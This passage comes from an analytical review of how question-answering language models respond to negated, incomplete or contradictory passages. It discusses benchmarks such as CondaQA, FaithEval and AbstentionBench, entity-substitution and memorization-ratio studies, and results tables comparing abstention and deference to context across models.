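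Full coverage is the fairer test, but few questions qualify. With one passage, the program could edit every answer sentence for 52% of the questions the model had answered correctly, but with 100 passages this fell to 15% (16% for infilling). Chen and colleagues don't give the number of questions behind these percentages. The Bills question comes from Natural Questions, and the version used in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) has 8,757 development questions. The model gets about 52% of them right, so full coverage with 100 passages would leave around 690, or under 400 if the answer also had to be a name, date or number, as in the researchers' other tests. A sample of 400 questions would be enough to estimate a rate of 71% to within about 5 points.

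The bigger concern is that the 15% must consist largely of questions whose answers appear in only a few passages. In the tests with replaced answers, the answer appeared in an average of 16.7 of the 100 passages, and the verb program could edit about two-thirds of answer mentions. If each mention had an independent two-thirds chance of being editable, the program could edit all of 17 mentions about 0.1% of the time, but all of three mentions about 30% of the time. Nobody has measured what this model does when 17 passages all deny the original answer. It might stop giving that answer, or the repetition might make it more likely to give it.

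The same selection makes it hard to compare results for one passage with results for 100, because the two columns cover different sets of questions. Under full coverage, the repeat rate is 2 to 5 points lower with 100 passages. This may be because they offer more alternative answers, but a gap this small could easily come from the difference in questions.

### What happened to confidence

Chen and colleagues compared the model's confidence before and after each edit, using both the probability of the generated answer and the score from their calibrator. Their appendix gives the percentage of cases in which each measure fell.

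| Edit | Answer probability fell | Calibrator score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Modality | 62.8 | 66.3 |
| Future | 58.9 | 62.9 |
| Infilling | 60.6 | 64.4 |

The calibrator figures conflict with the 30–40% in the main text, which is probably the share of cases in which the score did *not* fall. Chen and colleagues kept both sets of figures in the version published at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. Their slides for the conference talk give confidence figures only for replaced answers, so the slides don't resolve the conflict.

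Chen and colleagues write in the main text that the model is less sensitive to the future edit. This agrees with the table as labelled, where that edit has the fewest drops. If the labels were reversed, it would have the most.

The researchers' plot also suggests that most scores fell. It shows the ratio of the calibrator's score after the edit to its score before, on a logarithmic scale where zero means no change. For all four edits, the plot is a bell-shaped curve centered slightly below zero. If only 30–40% of the scores had fallen, the center should be above zero.

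On either reading, the calibrator's score did not fall in at least 30% of the negated cases, and the typical change was small. A drop to near-zero confidence in 1995 would appear far to the left on the plot. The claim that confidence fell in only a minority of cases isn't supported. The plot gives only ratios, so it can't show that the scores started high, although they probably did for questions the model had answered correctly.

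Even if 70% of scores fall, this is weaker evidence of sensitivity than it seems, because about half would fall if the edits only added random noise. The researchers also kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. This favors questions with unusually high scores, which tend to fall after almost any change. Without a control edit that preserves meaning, we can't tell how much of the difference between 50% and 70% comes from the meaning of "not".

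Chen and colleagues also don't specify whether the confidence results in the table are for full or partial coverage. Under partial coverage, some confidence in 1995 would be justified. They don't make clear, either, whether the score after the edit is always for the original answer. If the model switched from 1995 to 1993, a high score might be its confidence in 1993.

### A model that had to answer

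The model had never learned to abstain, so the test may show a lack of options rather than a failure to read. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva, 2024) reports that annotators of the original Natural Questions dataset found no relevant passage for 50.5% of the questions and no straightforward answer for another 14.7%. Lee and colleagues kept only questions with answers of at most five tokens, and later work, including Fusion-in-Decoder, adopted their version.

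Training may even have rewarded unsupported answers. If retrieval failed about as often on the training questions as on the development questions, then for roughly one training question in nine, none of the passages contained the reference answer, but the model was still trained to produce it.

If a model must answer, 1995 is still the best guess when the passage says "might win" or "will win." Repeat rates of 84% and 87% are then no sign of bad reading, and only the model's confidence should fall. Negation rules 1995 out, so a model that has to guess should choose another year. A single passage may not mention one, but 100 passages will usually mention several. The 71% repeat rate for negation with 100 passages is therefore the hardest to explain as a reasonable guess.

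The objection also makes confidence more important, because it was the model's only way to signal doubt. A newer experiment suggests that confidence is a poor signal of doubt in models trained only to answer. In *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to answer from passages, then tested it on questions with and without the supporting documents. It answered every time, and its confidence barely distinguished the two situations. To keep the error rate at or below 10% by giving only its most confident answers, it could respond to just 1.33% of the cases. Given its accuracy, a perfect confidence score would have allowed about 36%. These tests removed the support instead of negating it, and removal should, if anything, be easier to detect.

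One possible solution is to train models to abstain. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained generative models to output "unanswerable" when a passage was irrelevant. Abdumalikov and colleagues trained T5-XL on the same kind of data, with randomly chosen passages as the unanswerable cases. The model abstained on 98% of new random passages, but on only 1.1% of passages that discussed the question without answering it, such as a paragraph praising the actor who played King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones* without naming him. It had apparently learned to recognize a change of topic, which does not help with the Bills passage, where the topic stays the same.

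After the researchers added the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 to the training data, the model abstained on 99.9% of the related passages. So a generative model can learn to abstain when a passage is on topic but lacks the answer. The researchers didn't test negated passages, though. A passage that omits the actor's name is a simpler case than one that names an actor and denies that he played the part.

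Li and colleagues did test negation. They trained another copy of Qwen3-8B to answer when the supporting documents were present and to write "Insufficient information." when they were missing. This copy never answered when retrieval missed the evidence, and it was as accurate as the first copy when the evidence was present. But when negation removed the support, it answered 99.3% of the time.

That figure counts any answer, including some that may have differed from the original. The model's training examples of abstaining also covered only missing documents, never a document that denied the answer. But the model could abstain and did so reliably in other cases, so the lack of a way to abstain can't explain why it kept answering here.

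## Current language models given negated, incomplete or contradictory passages

Li and colleagues' result for negated passages comes from one small model. Researchers have now tested dozens of instruction-following models, which developers train on a wide range of written requests and which can abstain when the prompt allows it. Most of these newer tests remove the supporting text or make it unclear instead of negating it, so the most detailed evidence on negation still comes from older models.

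### Four versions of one passage

*CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) is a dataset of 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages that contain a negation. It covers 219 ways of expressing negation, from "not" and "without" to the prefix in "illegal". Crowdworkers edited each passage in three ways and asked questions about what it implies.

One passage describes alcohol rules during the coronavirus outbreak of 2020. Suppose the question is whether someone could take a bottle of wine to a friend's house. (The scope edit below comes from the dataset. The question and the other two edits are only illustrations.)

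| Version | Rule in the passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Selling alcohol and transporting it outside the home are both illegal | No |
| Paraphrase edit | Both are against the law | No |
| Scope edit | Selling is illegal, but transporting remains legal | Yes |
| Affirmative edit | Both remain legal | Yes |

The consistency score is the share of questions that a model gets right for all four versions. The best model in 2022 was UnifiedQA-v2 with 3 billion parameters, a version of T5 trained on 20 other question-answering datasets before CondaQA. It answered 73% of individual questions correctly, but its consistency was only 42%. People answered 92% of individual questions correctly and had a consistency of 82%. Consistency is the more demanding measure because guessing rarely gets all four versions right. A program that always answers "no" gets 48% of individual questions right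 but has a consistency of 1%.

When the best model was right about the original passage, it was also right after 91% of the scope edits that left the answer unchanged, but after only 63% of those that changed it. Almost all the answers in CondaQA are "yes", "no" or "don't know", and the model rarely chose "don't know", so in most of the remaining 37% it probably repeated its original answer.

Ravichander and colleagues also examined 1,080 pairs of passages in which removing the negation changes the answer. The model changed its prediction for 43.5% of them. The researchers contrast this with two studies from 2020 and conclude that models are somewhat sensitive to negation. That seems right, and the true rate may be higher than 43.5%. Affirmative edits changed the correct answer to 77.7% of questions, and a model can only answer both versions of those questions correctly if it changes its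 prediction. If the model did so 43.5% of the time, it could have been right about both the original and the affirmative edit for at most 56.1% of all questions, even with no mistakes on the rest, but the published figure is 57.2%. The model probably changed its answer a little over half the time.

### InstructGPT under deletion and negation

Text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's early instruction-following InstructGPT models, had a consistency of 20% on CondaQA after seeing eight or nine examples in its prompt. This rose to 27% when Ravichander and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step. Reasoning helped when the passage was edited to be affirmative, raising the share of questions the model got right for both the original and the edit from 34% to 45%. The same share for paraphrases stayed at 64%.

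Chaturvedi and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, the same altered stories as the extractive models. After deletion, with the bare answer put back at the end, text-davinci-002 gave the original answer for 46% of the CoQA questions and text-davinci-003 for 28%. On HotpotQA, the figures were 14% and 26%. These scores are hard to interpret because the prompt contained only the text and the questions, with no instruction to abstain, and the researchers don't report how the two models scored on the intact passages. Exact match probably also missed some repeats of the original answer, since text-davinci-002 had an F1 score of 32 on HotpotQA.

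The negation test is easier to interpret because it uses yes/no questions. Text-davinci-002 failed to give the new answer to 39% of the CoQA questions it had first answered correctly, and text-davinci-003 failed on 40%. On HotpotQA, their failure rates were 60% and 43%. RoBERTa-large, a far smaller extractive model, had failure rates of 29% on CoQA and 42% on HotpotQA. It had the advantage of training on both datasets, but the larger models' failure rates show that greater size and instruction training had not solved the problem by then.

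### Models with an instruction to answer "unknown"

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models released up to September 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took about 2,400 questions from ten datasets and had a language model rewrite each question's passage so that it stayed on topic but no longer supported the answer. In every prompt, they told the tested model to use only the passage and to answer "unknown" if the information wasn't there.

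One passage gives the share of Dallas commuters who drove alone in 2009, but its figures for carpooling (12.8%) and transit (3.5%) are from 2015. The question is whether more commuters carpooled or took transit in 2009. The right answer is "unknown", although the 2015 gap is wide enough to make carpooling a sensible guess.

All the models scored lower on the rewritten passages than on the originals, by between 13.6 and 68.4 percentage points. Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters, had the largest gap. It answered 75.8% of the original questions correctly, close to the best score of 80.1%, but abstained on only 7.4% of the rewritten passages, even though it had clear permission to abstain.

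The models abstained more often when Ming and colleagues asked them to explain their answers, and the best one reached 71.8%. The researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting, which normally means that a model reasons before it answers. But they asked for a brief answer first and the reasoning afterward, so the written reasoning can't have influenced the answer. They also counted a response as correct if it mentioned the expected answer anywhere. A longer response has more chances to mention "unknown", so some of the improvement may come from the scoring.

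Another part of the benchmark has 1,500 questions, each with passages that support different answers. In one example, a document calls the tiger in *Life of Pi* Richard Parker and another calls it William Shakespeare. The prompt told the models to answer "conflict" in such cases. OpenAI's GPT-4 models did so 89% of the time on average, but the Phi-3 models only 6%. Most models could read the new passages well enough on their own. Command R, for instance, gave the expected answer for 88% of the new passages and 81% of the originals. Its difficulty was in noticing or reporting that the two disagreed. (The benchmark also has passages that contradict well-known facts, which mainly test how much a model relies on stored knowledge.)

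With normal passages, adding the instruction to report conflicts lowered average accuracy from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. The researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that the models adjusted their answers to what the user seemed to expect. A simpler explanation for at least some of the drop is that the instruction also told models to answer "conflict" if the passage contained multiple answers, and some ordinary questions have more than one acceptable answer.

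*Thomson* (2026) includes FaithEval's unanswerable and inconsistent questions among its tests and relates them to legal work, where case materials may be incomplete or contradict each other.

### The same question with and without support

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, asked each question twice, once with a passage that supports the answer and once with a slightly edited version that doesn't. They tested 27 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. They ran 12 of these with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, for a total of 39 configurations.

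The edits depended on the type of question. For 1,000 questions that require several facts, the researchers replaced one of the facts with something irrelevant. For 762 questions from SQuAD, a language model removed or blurred the key information, and two graduate students checked the result. Each of another 791 questions had a factual passage, a passage that contradicted known facts, and an edited version of each. In every prompt, the researchers instructed the model being tested to answer only from the passage, and to write "I don't know" if it couldn't.

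The table gives percentages for some of the configurations, averaged over the four sets of passages. A model is right both times if it answers correctly from the supporting passage and abstains on the edited one.

| Model | Answered without support | Abstained despite support | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 8.7 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.2 | 9.8 | 50.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 32.4 |
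| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning off | 32.1 | 5.6 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning on | 17.3 | 8.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning off | 27.9 | 6.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning on | 56.6 | 2.1 | 33.8 |

In 34 of the 39 configurations (35 by Zhang and colleagues' count), the model answered without support more often than it abstained when it had support. Olmo 3 7B is an exception, and it shows why models should also be tested on intact passages. It had the lowest rate of unsupported answers of any model, but it also abstained on almost half of the questions it should have answered.

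The best configuration was right both times for 64% of questions. The passages that contradict known facts lower this average, because even the best models found the stated answer in them only about half the time. On the SQuAD questions alone, Gemma 4 31B was right both times for 75% and answered without support 20% of the time. That is much better than the models of 2022, but 20% is still a lot for a model explicitly told to abstain.

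Zhang and colleagues note that the combined score is lower than the separate scores for answering and abstaining, and suggest that doing well on each may not mean that a model can switch between them. But the combined score has to be lower unless the same questions cause both kinds of failure. Gemma 4 31B answered correctly on 94.1% of the intact SQuAD passages and abstained on 80.1% of the edited ones. If these successes were independent, it would be right both times on about 75% of questions, and it scored 75.3%. The combined score therefore adds little to the two separate scores. Asking each question twice is useful because it rules out differences between questions as an explanation for the different results on intact and edited passages.

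Questions that require several facts produced the most unsupported answers in most configurations. Qwen3.6 27B with reasoning off answered 41% of these without support, compared with 26% of the SQuAD questions. The researchers kept all 1,000 of these questions and describe manual checks only for the other sets, so some may be answerable without the missing fact. Models can also guess or recall some answers. Zhang and colleagues treat any correct answer to an edited passage as a sign of stored knowledge, although this also counts lucky guesses. They find that larger models give more of these correct answers in most model families.

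None of these edits is designed to insert a "not". A negated passage may well be harder, as it was for Li and colleagues' model. Negated questions are a different task, because the passage still supports an answer. The 2026 tests also leave out this year's leading commercial models, so it isn't clear how often those models answer without support.

### Model size and reasoning

*AbstentionBench* includes more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain, drawn from 20 datasets. It tests 20 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On average, model size had almost no effect on how often models abstained. Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 8 billion parameters as with 70 billion or 405 billion.

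But this average covers six kinds of question, including ones that rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Only one kind involves a context that lacks necessary details, and passage-based tests of that kind are more favorable to large models. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 improved on the 8-billion version's abstention on FaithEval by 10.3 points. It also gave fewer unsupported answers in Zhang and colleagues' test, 29% compared with 49%.

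Larger models don't reliably do better. With reasoning off, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) answered without support 48% of the time, the 8-billion version 18% and the 32-billion version 34%. Part of this pattern comes from a general tendency to abstain, since the 8-billion version also abstained on 27% of the questions it should have answered. The share of questions that the Qwen3 models got right both times rose from 27% for the smallest to 55% at 14 billion parameters, then fell to 52% at 32 billion.

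Reasoning has a larger effect, and it usually makes abstention worse. In *AbstentionBench*, extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average in two models, compared with the models they were built on. Letting the models reason for longer made their answers more accurate but generally reduced abstention further. They often invented the missing details, or gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that the reasoning models it tested could internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but didn't abstain on the unsolvable ones.

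Zhang and colleagues ran 12 models with reasoning on and off. Turning it on raised the rate of unsupported answers by 15 to 36 percentage points in 10 of them. In Qwen3.6 27B, the rate rose from 28% to 57%. It barely changed in Qwen3.5 2B and fell from 32% to 17% in Qwen3.5 9B, which gave that model the best combined score of any configuration. Reasoning therefore doesn't always make a model answer too often, but nobody has explained why Qwen3.5 9B differs from the larger and smaller models in its family.

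A likely reason for the usual pattern is that developers training models to reason often reward a final answer that matches a known solution and treat "I don't know" as wrong, which makes guessing a better strategy than abstaining. *AbstentionBench* supports this explanation with a series of models saved at successive stages of training. Training as a whole increased abstention for most kinds of question, though it helped little when the context lacked details. The stage that used this kind of reward reduced abstention.

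This can be consistent with the InstructGPT result, in which reasoning helped a model respond to changes in negation. Most CondaQA questions have a definite answer, so a model has to work out what the passage implies but usually doesn't need to abstain. Reasoning could help a model see that "did not win" rules out 1995, but the model might still name a year instead of abstaining.

Explicit instructions help only partly. *AbstentionBench* finds that a carefully written system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) makes models abstain more often, but not reliably. The failures on FaithEval and in Zhang and colleagues' tests all happened with such an instruction already in the prompt.

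### Edits that should leave the answer alone

Models also make the opposite mistake and stop answering correctly after a harmless edit. In *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026) tested 42 models by replacing Wikipedia passages with later revisions made by real editors. They kept a question only if all its reference answers still appeared in the new text.

This filter checks whether the words of the answer appear in the passage, but not whether the passage supports the answer. If an editor had changed "won" to "did not win", "1995" would still be in the passage, and the question would have stayed in the test. The researchers therefore had three people check 210 cases in which BERT or a similar model had been right before the edit and wrong after it. People could still answer 86% of them. Of the other 29, 26 were questions that had no answer in the original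 passage either, so the edits probably didn't make them unanswerable.

On the full SQuAD test sets, these older models lost at most 3% of their F1 score. Wu and colleagues then collected cases where the older models had failed and tested newer models on them. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained a correct answer, for 234 answerable questions and for a second set of 442 questions, about half of them unanswerable.

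| Model | Answerable, original | Answerable, revised | Mixed set, original | Mixed set, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 93.2 | 85.9 | 80.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 | 73.9 | 61.3 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.3 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 74.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 53.4 | 50.0 | 32.8 | 23.5 |

Every newer model got worse on both sets. Wu and colleagues highlight a 28% drop, in which Falcon 7B fell about 9 points, from 32.8 to 23.5. The questions were chosen without using the newer models, so selection alone doesn't explain their losses. But the questions are unusually difficult, and typical edits lower scores less. On the full test set of BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions, 11 newer models lost between 3% and 5% of their scores. On HotpotQA none lost more than 2.4%, and on two other datasets a few models improved.

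The older models sometimes failed even when the edit left the sentence containing the answer unchanged. That sentence was unchanged for 34.5% of the answerable questions they got wrong after the edit, compared with 71.5% of those they still got right, so changes to it did more harm than edits elsewhere in the passage.

Chen and colleagues' experiment tested models on negated passages without using harmless edits as a control. Such a test gives a model credit for changing its answer by accident. If a test uses only harmless edits, a model that ignores every edit would get a perfect score. Training a model only to withstand harmless edits could also make it less sensitive to the edits that matter.

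CondaQA's results are still useful because it includes, for the same passages, both edits that change the answer and edits that don't. After correct answers to the original passage, the best model changed its answer for at least 63% of the scope edits that required a change, but for only 9% of those that didn't. This gap of at least 54 points shows that the model often responded to the meaning of the edits, despite its many errors. The newer tests, FaithEval and Zhang and colleagues' test, compare altered passages with the originals, but neither adds an equally small edit that leaves the answer unchanged, so some of the abstentions they count as correct may be reactions to awkward rewriting.

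## Passage or stored knowledge: what the answer rests on

If a model still answers 1995 after an edit changes "won" to "did not win", it may have copied the year from the altered sentence or recalled it from training. We can't tell which from the answer alone, because the year is still in the sentence. If the edit instead changes the year to 1936 in every passage, a model that still answers 1995 can't have copied it.

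Researchers call this edit entity substitution. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, wrote a program that makes the edit automatically. In one example, the question is who the United States fought in World War I, and the passage reports a declaration of war on Germany. The program changes "Germany" to "Taiwan", an answer of the same type picked at random from the dataset. The model still answered "Germany". The edits aren't perfect. Human graders found 84% of the edited passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, and picked out the expected answer in 82% of the edited passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

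### The memorization ratio

Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the intact passage. Let p_o be the share of edited cases in which it gives the original answer, and p_s the share in which it gives the substitute. The memorization ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Chen and colleagues quote rates from the 2021 study in which a model, after substitution, gave the original answer to 17% of questions, the substitute to 47% and something else to 36%. Its ratio is 17 / (17 + 47), or 27%.

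The ratio leaves out the other 36 of every 100 answers. Longpre and colleagues read a sample of 40 such answers and found that nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. When an edited passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird" (the correct translation is "the crazy chicken"). If that sample is typical, the model made up about 17 answers per 100 questions, as many as it recalled correctly.

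A low ratio can also mislead, because it can't distinguish a model that follows the passage from one that never knew the original answer, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out. Answering correctly from an intact passage doesn't show that the model could have answered without it. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) therefore tested recall separately. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name the author of any book in the test, so their failure to give the true author after a false statement doesn't show how closely they read that statement.

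### Why a hundred passages gave a different result from one

Longpre and colleagues trained T5 with one retrieved passage per question. When they replaced the answer in that passage, the model still gave the original answer 17% of the time. Chen and colleagues gave Fusion-in-Decoder 100 passages and replaced the answer in all of them. It gave the original answer 2.4% of the time on Natural Questions and 4.9% on TriviaQA.

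Chen and colleagues also trained versions of the model with different numbers of passages and tested each with just one. This helps show whether a hundred passages simply outweigh the model's memory. The table gives their results on Natural Questions, in percent.

| Passages per question in training | Retrieved passages include the answer | Original answer after substitution | Memorization ratio |
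|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 83.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 86.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 88.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The model trained with 100 passages rarely gave the original answer even when it had only one passage to read, so the difference must come from training. When retrieval misses the answer during training, the model can learn to produce it only by memorizing it. Retrieval misses the answer for about half the questions with one passage but only about 11% with 100, so a model trained with 100 passages can usually copy the answer.

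The number of passages and the quality of retrieval rise together in this table, but Longpre and colleagues had already separated them. They always trained with one passage and varied its rank in the retriever's results. The ratio was higher when the training passages contained the answer less often.

Retrieval quality doesn't fully explain the memorization ratio, though. With one passage per question, retrieval found the answer more often on TriviaQA (67%) than on Natural Questions (49%), yet the memorization ratio was also higher on TriviaQA (35% compared with 14%). Model size also affects the ratio. For questions whose answers had appeared in training, Longpre and colleagues' tests showed it rising from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

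Whether the answer had appeared in training made a large difference. For test questions with such answers, Longpre and colleagues report a ratio of 27.1%, and for the rest only 1.5%. The first figure matches the 27% that Chen and colleagues quote, so the famous 17% probably describes only questions with familiar answers. The fair comparison for Fusion-in-Decoder is then its ratio on the same kind of question, which was 4.1%. That is still far lower. (On unfamiliar answers it was 0.5%, which led Chen and colleagues to conclude that almost all the recalled answers came from training on question-answering data, not from T5's earlier training on general text.)

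Recall can't explain much of this model's 71% repeat rate after negation, so the model must have copied most of the repeated answers from the altered sentences. But stored knowledge could still influence which answer a model copies when the passages contain several possible answers.

### When the passages disagree

Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing the answer in only some of the passages that contained it. When they changed a random half of those passages, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 59% and 15% on TriviaQA.

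The preference for the original answer is also clear when each answer appears in only a quarter of the relevant passages. Under that condition, on a subset of Natural Questions, the original answer was chosen 28% of the time and the substitute 6%.

Chen and colleagues infer that the model uses stored knowledge to break ties. Differences in the passages' ranking can't explain the result, because half the passages were altered at random, so the most relevant one should support each answer equally often. But a random substitute may fit its surroundings badly. For example, one replacement made "Heartbreak Hotel" the Lions' opponent on Thanksgiving. The researchers also tried substitutes that were correct under another reading of the question, and the split was almost the same, at 51% to 27%. Even these substitutes may fit the question better than the sentence they were placed in.

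Memory from question-answering training explains only part of the preference for original answers. With half the passages changed, the memorization ratio on Natural Questions was 71% for answers that had appeared in that training and still 62% for answers that hadn't. A model with no preference would score 50%. T5's earlier training might explain the rest, or the original answers might fit the text better.

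The model also gives a few passages much more weight than others. When only the three passages with the highest attention scores kept the original answer, the model gave that answer 69% of the time and the substitute 12%, even though about 14 other passages on average contained the substitute. The number of passages supporting each answer is therefore a poor predictor of the model's response.

Confidence was also a poor guide. On Natural Questions, the answer's probability fell in 48% of cases when Chen and colleagues changed a quarter of the passages and in 52% when they changed all of them. The calibrator's score fell in 56–57% of cases, however many passages they changed. They see no clear connection between confidence and the share of passages changed. That is right for Natural Questions, but on TriviaQA the answer's probability fell more often as they changed more passages, from 62%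 of cases to 74%.

They describe these figures as confidence in the correct answer, but that is hard to believe. When every passage was changed, the model stopped giving the original answer about 98% of the time, so that answer's probability must have fallen in far more than 52% of cases. The figures probably describe confidence in whichever answer the model gave. If so, steady confidence is a problem only when the passages disagree, not when they all give 1936. When they disagree, random variation would produce a fall in about half the cases.

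In the one-passage study, confidence fell more often, but least often when T5 repeated the original answer, which is when a warning would have been most useful. On questions with familiar answers, it fell in 62% of those cases, compared with 86% of cases in which T5 gave neither answer.

### True answers in sentences that don't support them

Abdumalikov and colleagues tested whether memory influences a model's answers even when the passage contains no contradiction. They had ChatGPT write short paragraphs that discussed a question and mentioned the true answer without connecting the two. T5-XL chose the true answer 70.7% of the time and some other phrase from the paragraph 2.4% of the time. The researchers see this as possible confirmation bias, a tendency to favor answers that match the model's stored knowledge.

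The paper's control shows that most of the effect has a cause other than memory. With a false answer in the same position, the model still chose that answer 60.2% of the time, compared with 3.2% for other phrases, a ratio of about 19 to 1. Familiarity added about 10 percentage points, and the position and type of the phrase probably account for most of the effect.

Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, reached a similar result with a different method. They tested 15 systems on five datasets and sorted the questions by whether each system could answer them without a passage. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they replaced the answer in the passage and checked whether six models chose the replacement. Longformer's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 66.3% on questions it could already answer and from 98.4% to 71.4%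 on the others. Prior knowledge made all six models less likely to follow the altered passage, but only by 3 to 7 percentage points.

The true gap is probably larger, because some of the "known" answers were lucky guesses. BERT got 52.7% of the SciQ questions right without a passage. If it guessed at random among four options whenever it didn't know, about 30% of those correct answers were luck. On a medical dataset where it scored 31.1%, the same reasoning gives about 74%, so the lack of a consistent pattern in those results isn't surprising.

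### Current models and contradicting documents

Newer models often accept a passage's wrong answer over their own correct one, even though they know far more than T5 and so have more opportunity to override the passage. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked six models 1,294 questions with and without documents, many of which contained planted errors. When a model had been right on its own and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 31%. Models were less likely to switch when they had been confident in their first answer or when the error was extreme.

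A model that rejects an extreme error in a document may still answer wrongly. In one ClashEval example, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answers 20 mg when it has no document. It accepts a document that gives 45 mg, but rejects one that gives 300 mg and answers 20 mg again.

The most recent results show even more deference. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. Many of the questions were obscure, and GPT-5.5 could answer only 62% without the false sentence. Ignorance doesn't explain the deference, though, because in a version of the test where the prompt also reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it switched as often on questions it had got right as on those it had got wrong.

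Both models resisted more when their own answer stood in the conversation as an earlier turn. They then switched about 85% of the time overall and just over 70% for the best-known facts. An instruction to use their own knowledge reduced this to 6–8%. (Jeripity Venkata contrasts such results with a 47% rate of ignoring the document in the 2021 study. That is a misreading: 47% was the share of answers that *followed* the passage.)

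Telling a model to ignore the passage doesn't always work so well. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to do this and rely on its own knowledge. It scored 89% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 72% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 34% when the contradiction was plausible. The questions came from datasets in which more than one answer can be acceptable, so the model's stored knowledge may have been less firm than it is for a question such as who directed a film. The passages also contained more that could sway its answer than a single sentence does.

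Fouilhé and colleagues found that the wording of the question can matter more than the model. They gave 31 open-weight models statements like "The capital of Poland is London" and asked for the capital. Qwen3-14B always favored the false city when the prompt used a question-and-answer format. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it favored the true capital 95% of the time. "Of course" is a strong hint that common knowledge is wanted, and the researchers didn't use the chat format these models normally receive. Even so, one prompt isn't enough to classify a model as relying on passages or on stored knowledge.

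Outside question answering, the conflict between input and stored knowledge can almost disappear. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models write text from true and false data in four languages. The texts based on false data scored only 0.05 points lower for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Stored knowledge seems to interfere little when a model only has to copy a given fact into a sentence.

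### Is a true answer an error if the passage contradicts it?

The actual Bills did win their division in 1995. Suppose a model knows this, reads the edited passage and still answers 1995. The argument that it has made an error goes as follows:

- The model's task is to answer from the passage.
- The passage doesn't support 1995.
- In that task, an unsupported answer is an error even if it is true.

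After a clean negation, it is hard to dispute that the passage no longer supports the answer. The disagreement is mostly about what the model was asked to do. If the prompt tells the model to use only the passage, as in FaithEval, the model is wrong to answer 1995, even though that year is correct. But a person who types a question into a search system may never see the passage, and presumably wants to know when the Bills won.

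The defense also assumes that the model answered 1995 because its stored knowledge overrode the passage. This doesn't fit Fusion-in-Decoder well. If its stored knowledge overrode false passages, it should also answer 1995 when the passage gives 1936, but it almost never did. At most, stored knowledge may have helped it choose among the years in its context.

**The case for following the passage.** Shaier and colleagues argue that a relevant context should always take priority over stored knowledge, because the world changes. Stored knowledge alone can't show whether a conflicting passage is false or just newer. Fouilhé and colleagues use the soccer World Cup as an example. Argentina were champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model with older training data would treat a correct report of Spain's win as an error. The 1995 answer has the same weakness, since the Bills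 have won the division again since 2020.

Some evidence suggests that models resist a contradicting context more when the fact is changeable, even though those are the facts for which a new document is most useful. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports this effect, and finds that a fact's changeability predicts resistance better than its popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but mostly tested stable facts, such as who directed a film, and counted edits to a subject's whole database entry instead of to the fact in question.

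Longpre and colleagues add that a system is harder to interpret when its answers depart from the retrieved text. A user can check a passage but not the knowledge stored in a model.

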